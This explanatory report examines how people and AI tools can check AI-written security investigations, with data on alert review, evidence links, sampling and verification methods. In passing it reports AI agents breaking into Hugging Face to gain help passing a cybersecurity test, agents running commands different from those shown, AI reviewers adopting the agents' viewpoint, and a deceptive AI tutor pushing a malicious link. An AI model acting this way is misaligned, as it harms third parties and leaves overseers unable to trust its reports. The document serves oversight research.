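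| Login alert: correct conclusion | 63% | 85% |
| Login alert: average time | 78 minutes | 30 minutes |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) counted a conclusion as correct if the participant recognised whether the case needed further action. The advertised gains of "22–29%" are differences in percentage points. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives higher scores for the group without AI, 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The advertised gains are consistent with the alliance's own, lower scores for that group.

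The alliance also scored how many of seven expected steps each investigation covered. Between the first alert and the second, this score fell by 29% with ordinary tools and by 16% with AI. The alliance attributes the drop to fatigue, so the AI may have helped tired people remember steps. But the second alert may have been harder to investigate thoroughly.

Neither the alliance's summaries nor Dropzone AI's mention a wrong verdict from the AI, planted or accidental. If the AI was right both times, a participant who copied its conclusions without thinking would have scored 100%, and the results would show the benefit of following a correct AI. The 15% who got the login alert wrong despite having AI may have followed a mistake by the AI, misread a correct report or overruled it, and the published percentages don't distinguish these cases.

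Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, but on the storage alert, people without AI were wrong 32% of the time and people with it 3%. Virtualization Review takes the participants' confidence as a sign that they weren't relying on the AI too much, but people can be confident and still accept whatever a machine tells them.

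### The work of reviewing closed alerts

Even analysts who always recognized wrong "benign" verdicts would have to find them among many correct ones. Suppose an AI investigates 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are attacks. If it misses one attack and wrongly flags 50 harmless alerts, it gives 941 "benign" verdicts, of which one is wrong.

| | Flagged as malicious | Closed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 |
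| Harmless alerts | 50 | 940 |
| Total | 59 | 941 |
| Reading time at five minutes each | 4.9 hours | 78.4 hours |

Reading the flagged alerts takes about five hours, and roughly one in seven is an attack. Reading the closed ones takes about 78 hours, or two working weeks, and there is one error to find. The reviewer would on average reach it halfway through but would have to keep reading, because they wouldn't know it was the only one. These estimates assume five minutes per alert, which is optimistic for anything complicated, since participants in the alliance's experiment spent at least half an hour on an average case.

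They might then read the report that missed the attack and accept it. If they performed like the analysts who saw the Microsoft agent's verdicts, they would have a 54% chance of catching the missed attack and would wrongly reject about 130 of the 940 harmless cases. If they performed like the analysts without AI, they would have an 83% chance of catching it but would wrongly reject about 330. These figures only illustrate the scale of the problem, because reviewing alerts isn't the same as reviewing emails.

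The amount of reading depends on how common attacks are and how often the AI misses them:

| Assumptions | Closed cases per missed attack | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA's results in the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 18% attacks | 145 | 12 hours |
| The example above, 1% attacks | 941 | 78 hours |
| SIR-Bench's error rates, 1% attacks | about 2,465 | 205 hours |
| The example's error rates, 0.01% attacks | about 94,900 | 7,900 hours |

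The third row uses the error rates from *SIR-Bench*, whose AI missed a smaller share of attacks than the AI in the example. As an AI misses fewer attacks, a reviewer has to read more closed cases to find each one. The last row uses the attack rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite from a large SOC. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read full-time for about four years to find each missed attack.

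When attacks are common, review can be well worth the time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulation based on two days of activity with 73 attack cases. When a simulated human reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 of the attacks. When the AI isolated suspected attackers and closed harmless-looking alerts on its own, passing only unclear cases to a human, they contained 17, and human reviews fell from 76 a day to 6. Reviewing every alert therefore took 140 more reviews over the two days and contained 15 more attacks, or about nine extra reviews per additional attack contained.

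The automatic policy was faster when it worked, with a median time to containment of 8.9 minutes instead of 28.7. It also took about two wrongful actions a day, such as isolating an engineer who was responding to an incident.

Most security teams couldn't review every alert. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says that large companies get more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations never investigate nearly half of theirs. At the example's rates, 29 people would need a full eight-hour shift to read one day's closed alerts, which would include three missed attacks.

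An AI that misses one attack in ten may therefore still be an improvement. If a team left a random half of the 1,000 alerts unread, it would miss about five of the ten attacks. Real teams try to skip the least worrying alerts, so they would probably miss fewer.

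## Do links to logs and other evidence make an investigation checkable?

An AI that links each claim to a log line saves the reader from hunting for that line. The reader still has to find out three things about it:

- whether the record exists
- whether it supports the sentence that cites it
- whether it is a fair choice from the records available

Suppose the Lisbon report claims that all of Tuesday's logins to the bookkeeper's mailbox came from her laptop, and links to three login records. The firm's owner needs access to the records, but no security training, to open the links and see that the three logins are real. The links should lead to the mail system itself, because if they open the AI product's own summary, any misreading could appear in both the report and the summary.

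The owner can also see that three records don't show where *all* the logins came from. It is often harder to judge whether evidence supports a claim. For example, it took technical knowledge to see that GPT-4 had named a computer's account as the user affected by Qakbot.

The owner needs the full list of Tuesday's logins to judge whether the choice was fair. If that list contains a fourth login, from a phone, the bookkeeper can say whether the phone is hers. But if the AI had cited three program launches out of 40,000, a non-specialist could open the whole list and still not know which of the others mattered. The links also won't include evidence that the AI never looked for.

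### A report with nothing to open

Even specialists may be unable to check a report that doesn't identify its evidence. G DATA's *LLMs in Security Research* (2026) describes a case in which someone sent the security company's analysts a file that its software hadn't detected, with a link to an article that supposedly analysed the file as malware. The analysts found the file clean. The article was a few months old and gave no hash, or file fingerprint, so they couldn't tell whether it described the same file.

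With a hash, the analysts could have checked in seconds whether they had the same file the article described. If they did, the article was wrong by their analysis, but otherwise it might still have been right. The article did give the identifiers of some browser extensions, but by then those identifiers led to different files from the ones its author had examined, so the analysts could neither confirm nor refute the report.

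They also thought the article sounded AI-written. G DATA reasonably considers this irrelevant, because an article with the same gap would have been just as uncheckable if a person had written it.

McMahon's warning about LiteLLM was much easier to check because he named the package, version and file while PyPI was still distributing them, so other people could download the same file. After PyPI quarantined the package, people could no longer use the name and version number to download a copy, and anyone checking later needed a saved file and its hash.

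A link to a deleted log entry is no more useful than a missing hash. An investigation that someone may question in six months needs saved copies of its evidence, labeled with the machine and time each record came from.

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show where the file was. The AI companion at the university SOC cited a real malware hash that came from the alert's background reading, not from the computer under investigation.

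### Real evidence, weakened meaning

*Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng et al., 2026) tested explanations that cite real evidence but play down what it means. The researchers used scam messages from email, texts and social media. A detector classified each message as risky, and they extracted up to ten words that most influenced the classification. GPT-5.2 then wrote explanations that either treated those words as warning signs or explained them away.

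One message told customers that their bank had suspended their account and that they should update their details immediately. The faithful explanation called this a common phishing tactic. The misleading one cited the same suspension and request but described them as routine fraud prevention.

The 28 participants, whom the researchers recruited partly through university mailing lists, each saw nine messages with an explanation and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for explanations that used the detector's words in a plain style:

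| Quality rated | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.27 | 3.00 |
| Clarity | 4.27 | 3.50 |
| Reference to specific cues in the message | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| Appropriateness | 4.14 | 3.22 |
| Reasoning from the cues to the risk | 3.92 | 3.14 |

The helpfulness rating fell by more than a point, but the rating for citing evidence fell so little that the drop could be due to chance. An and colleagues call this a "grounding illusion" and warn that it could falsely reassure people.

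"Illusion" seems too strong, because the misleading explanations did refer to specific cues in the message, and participants who rated them highly for that were right. The lower ratings for helpfulness suggest that many also noticed a problem. The researchers didn't ask whether participants believed the message was a scam or what they would do with it, so the experiment can't show that anyone felt safer. The definition of helpfulness may also have revealed that the message was risky, since it was how well the explanation helped a user understand "why the message is risky".

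The comparison between people and AI judges has a similar problem. An and colleagues subtracted the average of three ratings (helpfulness, appropriateness and reasoning) from the rating for citing evidence. The gap was 0.54 for people, 1.92 for GPT-5.4 and 3.00 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they take as a sign that AI judges may trust cited evidence too much. But GPT-5.4 gave the misleading explanations a lower rating for citing evidence (3.44) than people did. Its gap was larger because it rated every one of them 1 out of 5 for helpfulness. A judge should have a large gap if it recognises that an explanation quotes a message accurately but draws a terrible conclusion from it.

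The experiment is better evidence about how to score reports. A company that rated its AI on how well it cited evidence would have given the faithful and misleading explanations nearly the same score. In a security investigation, an AI could cite the 286 failed logins for "daryl" and wrongly attribute them to a forgotten password. A reader who opened the log would find all 286 failed logins, so the citation would be accurate even though the explanation was wrong.

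### How often people open the sources

Those participants had the original message in front of them. Readers of an investigation usually have to click a link to see the evidence, and many people don't click.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI called Theta answered each one, and half its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate web pages.

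| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, which is probably why people with no help accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Links alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and increased acceptance of right ones by 6. An explanation alone made people accept more of both.

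An investigation report nearly always contains an explanation, so the fairest comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. Adding links reduced how often people accepted wrong answers only from about 83% to 77%.

One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants (61%) never opened a link. People opened at least one in 318 of the 1,232 cases that offered them (26%). When they did, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1, but still accepted 63% of wrong answers, compared with 76% when they left the links closed. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of person who opens links.

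*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors, distinguishes trying to verify an answer from succeeding. A security operations center that records how often its analysts open the cited logs would be measuring only attempts.

Unopened links may also do some harm. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Several participants said that links made an answer more credible just by being there.

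Readers could catch some of the mistakes without a link. One wrong answer from Theta put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this, and people accepted them 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other wrong explanations.

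The participants had little reason to try hard, since they earned the same $3.75 whatever they answered. Trained analysts with an incident to resolve would probably open more sources. But people also behave differently when someone is watching. Kim and colleagues first ran a small study in which 16 people used ChatGPT on a video call and thought aloud. They checked the sources in 64% of the cases that had them, and one person found that ChatGPT had the size of a Go board wrong. A company that watches a few analysts try a new report could easily overestimate how often they will use its links later.

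### Thousands of actions to check

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the passwords and keys involved, and separated real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

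Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. One person spending five minutes on each cluster would need about 523 hours to check them all.

The disclosure doesn't explain how staff checked the AI's work. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT company's summary of a later technical report, gives more detail. Hugging Face compared its published software packages with their expected hashes and found no changes. It also reviewed its source code for unauthorised edits and used network records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database. These are good checks on the most important conclusions because each relies on something other than the AI's reading of the attack log, but they don't show how many of the 6,280 clusters the AI got right.

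In the same technical report, noze says that a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, because the intruders had scrambled the rest. The investigators found the others after working out how to decode them. If the company had relied on that first scan, every item on its list could have been genuine and linked to the right log line. A reader who opened every link would then have found no mistakes, even though three-quarters of the stolen passwords and keys were missing from the list.

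An AI could also have raised false alarms. The intruders copied datasets that appear to hold solutions to hacking exercises, and an AI might mistake attack code in those files for a rootkit, which is malware that hides an intruder's presence. Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary mentions this mistake, but neither describes any misreadings by the AI, so the omission is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

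Hatagale (2026) explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the log came from a computer the intruders had taken over and used as their base, so it could be missing actions that left no trace there. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had in places run a different command from the one shown.

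Outsiders could check some of the story because the agents had left material in public. The security company HiddenLayer found 544 objects in two public repositories that the agents had used, and retrieved 510 of them. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by a group of independent researchers, includes a browsable collection of evidence and a dataset to download. Access to the evidence let the researchers add to the account as well as check it, and they report many behaviours by the agents that nobody had previously described.

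METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations working together as outside investigators, also had so much to read that they had to give much of it to AI. According to breached.company (2026), they found their AI analysts "often unreliable" and sometimes inclined to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing.

### What a random sample can show

Since nobody can read everything, an obvious compromise is to check a random sample. Suppose a reviewer at Hugging Face picks 300 of the 6,280 clusters at random, compares each with the log and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all clusters were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be about:

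0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or 4.9%

The reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but up to about 60 of the 6,280 clusters could still be wrong.

Now suppose that only one cluster is wrong, but it is the one that matters most. The AI has described the theft of customer data as a failed attempt. The chance that this cluster is in the sample is:

300 / 6,280 = 0.048, or 4.8%

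So the reviewer would miss it more than 95% of the time, even though the AI's error rate would be excellent, at 0.016%. Larger samples soon bring the plausible number of errors down, but the chance of including one particular cluster rises only in proportion to the work:

| Clusters checked, all correct | Wrong clusters that could plausibly remain | Chance of including the decisive one | Time at five minutes each |
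|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | up to 60 | 4.8% | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | up to 17 | 16% | 83 hours |
| 3,140 | up to 4 | 50% | 262 hours |

For a 95% chance of including it, the reviewer would have to check 5,966 clusters, which is nearly all of them.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every wrong cluster they see. If the reviewer caught only 45% of them, like the people who read raw traces of science problems in Palod and colleagues' experiment, a clean sample of 300 would be compatible with an error rate of about 2.2%. The chance of catching the decisive mistake would fall to about 2%.

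Starting with the actions that could do the most damage makes more sense than sampling at random. Hatagale reports that only 56 of the roughly 17,600 actions involved sending data out. A random sample of 300 would have a 38% chance of missing all 56, whereas a reviewer could read all of them in under five hours. But a theft that the AI had labelled a failed attempt wouldn't be among the 56, so the reviewer would still need to check some of the other actions.

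## Which checks catch more than reading does?

People seem to weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they might gain from it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments that tested this idea by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder ones, people with an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers, which fits the idea because checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were simpler or when right answers paid more.

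In a simplified version of this calculation, a check is worth making if:

time it takes < chance the report is wrong × chance the check catches it × time saved by catching it

Suppose one report in 100 is wrong, a check catches 80% of the wrong ones, and a firm loses 100 hours of work when it misses an attack. The check then saves the firm an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes, per report. A ten-minute check is worthwhile at that rate, but a six-hour reinvestigation isn't. An employee who would lose only five of the 100 hours would save just over two minutes per report on average, so they may skip the ten-minute check even though it would benefit the firm.

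*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further and argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The essay classifies 29 earlier results. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing only the AI's answer and confidence also worked. This is suggestive, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, apparently knowing each experiment's result.

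The results of Cohen and colleagues, whose explanations helped with logic questions but not with picture puzzles, fit the theory without testing it directly.

The maze also shows why some verdicts are harder to check than others. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check the claim by tracing that path. If the AI claims that there is no way out, the person has to search the whole maze, because finding one path blocked doesn't rule out the others.

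"This package contains a hidden file that starts a program" is a claim of the first kind, because anyone with the right tools can download the package and look. "No intruder has read the bookkeeper's mail this year" is of the second kind. This is one reason a "benign" verdict often takes more work to verify than a "malicious" one. Some negative claims are easy to check, though. A mailbox has a complete list of its forwarding rules, so the bookkeeper can confirm in a minute that there are none.

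### Repeating the finding

Reproducing a finding is useful because the result doesn't depend on the AI's account. McMahon did this by downloading a fresh copy of LiteLLM, and curl's maintainers can do it by running small programs that trigger a reported flaw. The evidence for this method comes mostly from such cases, which show that it can work but not how often non-specialists succeed.

People can check an AI's search by rerunning it, as the owner of the firm in Ghent could by listing Tuesday's logins. This takes minutes and little training, whereas running suspected malware safely takes technical skill. The harder part is choosing a test that would come out differently if the AI were wrong. Looking up a malware hash, for example, gives the same result whether or not the malware was ever on the computer.

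A successful test can also leave the explanation unchecked. If a program crashes as the AI predicted, the flaw is probably real, but the AI may have blamed the wrong line of code.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of intervention in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, it made people accept fewer wrong AI answers but also fewer right ones. People performed best with the designs they least liked and trusted.

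People who commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's can still switch from a right answer to a wrong one, as some pathologists did in *Stuck on Suggestions*. People can also hold on to a mistake. In an experiment reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues saw signs that some people who had formed a strong opinion while reading a long text then rejected a correct AI suggestion.

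The best argument for deciding first is that it makes agreement more informative. If an analyst writes "benign" before seeing that the AI also chose "benign", the team has two separate judgements. This requires a person to do a full investigation, so a busy team could do it only for a sample of alerts.

The person also has to be able to answer the question. The bookkeeper can write down where she was and which devices she used, but she can't decide in advance whether a pattern of network traffic is a port scan.

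### Giving people smaller questions

Non-specialists might do better if someone divided an investigation into questions they could answer. Xu and colleagues tested a version of this with people recruited online. GPT-5-mini split each problem into about nine smaller questions, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. It sent the roughly one in five questions with the lowest ratings to a person, then combined all the answers.

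The table covers the 122 test problems on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. It shows how many each approach got right, using the majority answer where several people worked on the same problem.

| Type of problem | Number | People unassisted | People given smaller questions | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Questions about a long story | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
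| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Spotting a deceptive AI | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

The method did worse overall than people working without it. It seems to suit problems made up of separate facts, but it did better on those by only two problems. People contributed little to the gain on long stories, since they received 0.5% of the smaller questions.

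The score of zero on deception is the most relevant result for security. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so all ten answers could be right and the deception would still go unnoticed.

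On a larger set of deception problems, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right. A security tool that has people check only its low-confidence steps could therefore leave its most serious mistakes unchecked.

We can't tell from the experiment whether people do better without seeing the AI's answers to the smaller questions, because Xu and colleagues describe a screen that displayed those answers but say elsewhere that participants didn't see them.

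It would make sense for a security specialist to write the questions in advance for each common type of alert. People without training can answer "Was this your laptop?" and "Who else could have used it?", but they may not know to ask both.

### Marking suspect steps

Software can also point readers to the steps most likely to be wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a reasoning trace into sentences and links each claim to the earlier claims it relies on. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims. For logical claims, it translates the sentences into formulas and uses a solver, a program for checking logic, to test whether the conclusion follows.

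Chen and colleagues compared ReasonDiag's results with human markings of 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 traces. ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5, when asked only whether each sentence was an error, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct.

At ReasonDiag's average rates, a trace with 100 checkable sentences and ten errors would get about 26 flags, eight of them correct. The reader would have 26 sentences to examine instead of 100, but two errors would go unflagged. Nearly half of the false flags came from the tool wrongly flagging an early step and then flagging the later steps that relied on it.

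Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two problems and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. The study had no comparison group, and Chen and colleagues didn't report how many errors the participants found, so the ratings don't show that the tool improves checking. One participant said that working out the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning.

ReasonDiag would also need changes for security work. It flags a factual claim when it can't find sources for it, but facts such as which laptop belongs to a firm's bookkeeper won't be on any website. It would have to search the firm's own records, and a reader would still have to judge whether those records were complete.

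### VERA: making the reasoning checkable by a program

A program can check an AI's reasoning more easily if the AI has to fill in a form. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to flaws in C and C++ code with a system called VERA.

In one example, a function removes an entry from a list, releases the entry's memory, and then tries to write the entry's name to a log. This is a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program uses memory it has already released, which may by then hold other data. An AI correctly reported a use-after-free but identified the wrong line as the cause. A misleading comment had led it to assume that an earlier command released the memory, when that command only removed the entry from an index. A programmer who followed the explanation could have changed the harmless line and left the flaw in place. A second AI read the explanation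 and missed the mistake.

VERA makes the first AI record its reasoning in four parts:

- the relevant variables and each operation on them
- the order of the operations, and whether the memory is reserved or released after each one
- whether each type of flaw is present
- the final verdict

In the example, the AI has to enter the claim that the earlier command releases the memory. VERA then searches the code for that release and doesn't find it. It also detects that the AI left out the real release a few lines later.

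VERA looks for eight types of error. Ordinary software does most of the checking, and an AI judges only what the software can't, such as whether a claim relies on an outside assumption. To test VERA, Hu and colleagues planted errors in the records by deleting steps, reversing the order of events and flipping verdicts, then counted how often VERA flagged the right part. They gave the same altered records to AI judges, which checked for the same eight types of error without the software.

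| Planted error | VERA caught | GPT-4.1 caught | Mistral Large caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable or operation missing or invented | 53–68% | 53–75% | 98–100% |
| Unsupported outside assumption | 20–100% | 25–47% | 90–100% |
| Step on an undeclared path through the code | 100% | 68–75% | 99–100% |
| Reliance on code that never runs | 44–91% | 20–35% | 100% |
| Step missing from the trace | 59–71% | 10–44% | 94–100% |
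| Wrong change of state, or wrong order | 100% | 0–50% | 100% |
| Two names for the same memory confused | 17–100% | 0–33% | 50–100% |
| Verdict contradicts the record | 100% | 86–100% | 89–100% |

The ranges cover five types of flaw. For the two kinds of error that VERA leaves to an AI, they also cover three AI judges. VERA's software checks raised false alarms at most 5% of the time. Mistral's false-alarm rate reached 26% for undeclared paths and 22% for code that never runs.

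Hu and colleagues argue that software is best at noticing what is missing, which fluent writing can hide from an AI. Their table only partly supports this. VERA missed about a third of the deleted or invented steps, while Mistral caught nearly all of them with very few false alarms. The paper's text gives VERA 91.5% for these errors, which doesn't match the table. VERA was most dependable at finding contradictions between entries in the form.

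### Right verdicts with flawed reasoning

VERA flagged errors about as often when the AI's verdict was right as when it was wrong. The verdict conflicted with the rest of the record in 64% of the right cases and 59% of the wrong ones. Wrong changes of state appeared in 39% of the cases in each group.

These flags therefore barely help a team decide which verdicts to reject. Suppose 60 of 100 verdicts are right. The conflict check would flag about 38 right verdicts and 24 wrong ones. If a team discarded all 62, about 43% of the remaining verdicts would be wrong, compared with 40% before. Hu and colleagues suggest that analysts could use VERA to filter out bad reports, but by their figures this check wouldn't make the remaining verdicts more accurate. It could still stop a programmer from repairing the wrong line.

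The result may not apply to a more accurate AI. In a separate test by Hu and colleagues, four models judged pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired, and got 46% to 60% of the verdicts right, when guessing would get 50%. At that accuracy, many right verdicts are lucky, so the reasoning behind them should look much like the reasoning behind wrong ones. If an AI were right 95% of the time, a flaw in its reasoning might be a better sign that its verdict is wrong.

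Two of Hu and colleagues' headline figures also need care. An AI judge found no error in 87% of the cases that VERA had flagged, but nobody confirmed that VERA was right each time, so the result doesn't establish their claim that AI judges miss 87% of the reasoning errors VERA exposes. In the published results of their manual review, between 19% and 34% of each model's answers contained claims that the code couldn't confirm, and 61% of the outside facts cited by one model, Sonnet 5, were wrong. Those findings are narrower than their claim that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims.

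### When is a second AI an independent check?

A second AI can repeat mistakes in whatever it reads. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this by giving AI models functions to check for flaws, along with notes from a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it. They falsified some of the notes, claiming either that the code contained a safety check that wasn't there (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

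The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False assurances also significantly reduced detection in four of seven newer models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and sometimes improved it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

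Like the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial, the models followed wrong "benign" verdicts more than wrong "malicious" ones. The maze offers a partial explanation. The AI can refute a false alarm by finding one check, but to refute a false assurance, it has to show that no check exists.

Failing to check the code seems to matter more, though. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to test each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. In its ordinary reviews, it had openly disputed only 28% of the false assurances.

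Telling the model to be careful did not reliably improve detection. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions and by 7 on a second set, a gain that could be due to chance. A separate request to test every note, followed by a list of the notes the code contradicted, worked better. On unseen functions with false assurances, it raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

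So a second check by the same model can help if it has a specific claim to test and the original material to test it against. Using a different model doesn't guarantee an independent check. In the study by Hu and colleagues, six models all wrongly called the same 103 safe functions vulnerable.

In an incident investigation, a second AI also needs to run its own searches. If it receives only the records that the first AI retrieved, it can't discover that the first search was too narrow. This happened in the study by Tsegai and colleagues, where two AI reviewers approved an investigation that had missed an attack. Preferably, the second AI shouldn't see the first AI's verdict. Even then, both AIs may be searching the same incomplete logs.

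### A backup at two in the morning

Suppose the firm in Ghent gets an alert because its file server sent 3 GB to an online storage service at 2 a.m. An AI reports that the nightly backup always runs at that time and that the firm uses this storage service. It cites real records and concludes that the transfer is benign.

But on Wednesday afternoon, an intruder had changed the account number in the backup settings, so the data went to the intruder's account with the same service. The firm's owner, who has no security training, has twenty minutes to check the report.

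| Method | What the owner does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Looks for a gap in the argument | Accepts the verdict |
| Opening the cited records | Confirms the time, size and storage service | Accepts the verdict, unless the owner compares account numbers |
| Deciding first | Writes down what the server should be doing at 2 a.m. | Expects a backup, so agrees with the AI |
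| Smaller questions | Answers "Is this our storage service?" and "Is this our account number?" | Only the second question reveals the problem |
| Marked steps | Examines the word "always", which a tool flags because the report cites only one night | May open earlier records and see that the account changed |
| Second AI, given only the report | Asks whether the reasoning is sound | Probably gets agreement |
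| Second AI, with access to the logs | Asks it to compare the destination with the previous 30 nights | Learns that the account changed |
| Repeating the finding | Signs in to the firm's storage account and looks for Thursday's backup | Finds that it is missing |

Looking for the backup takes about five minutes and requires no security knowledge. It is a good test because a genuine backup would be there. But a missing backup doesn't prove theft, since the transfer may have failed.

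A more careful intruder would have left the firm's account in place and added a second destination. The owner would then find Thursday's backup and have good reason to believe the AI. To discover the theft, someone would have to know that backup software can send copies to several places, and then check the settings or the record of outgoing traffic.

Once the backup turns out to be missing, the owner also needs a specialist to find out how the intruder reached the settings, which passwords the intruder had and whether they can still get in. The owner should call the specialist before correcting the account number, because overwriting it could destroy the best clue to where the data went.
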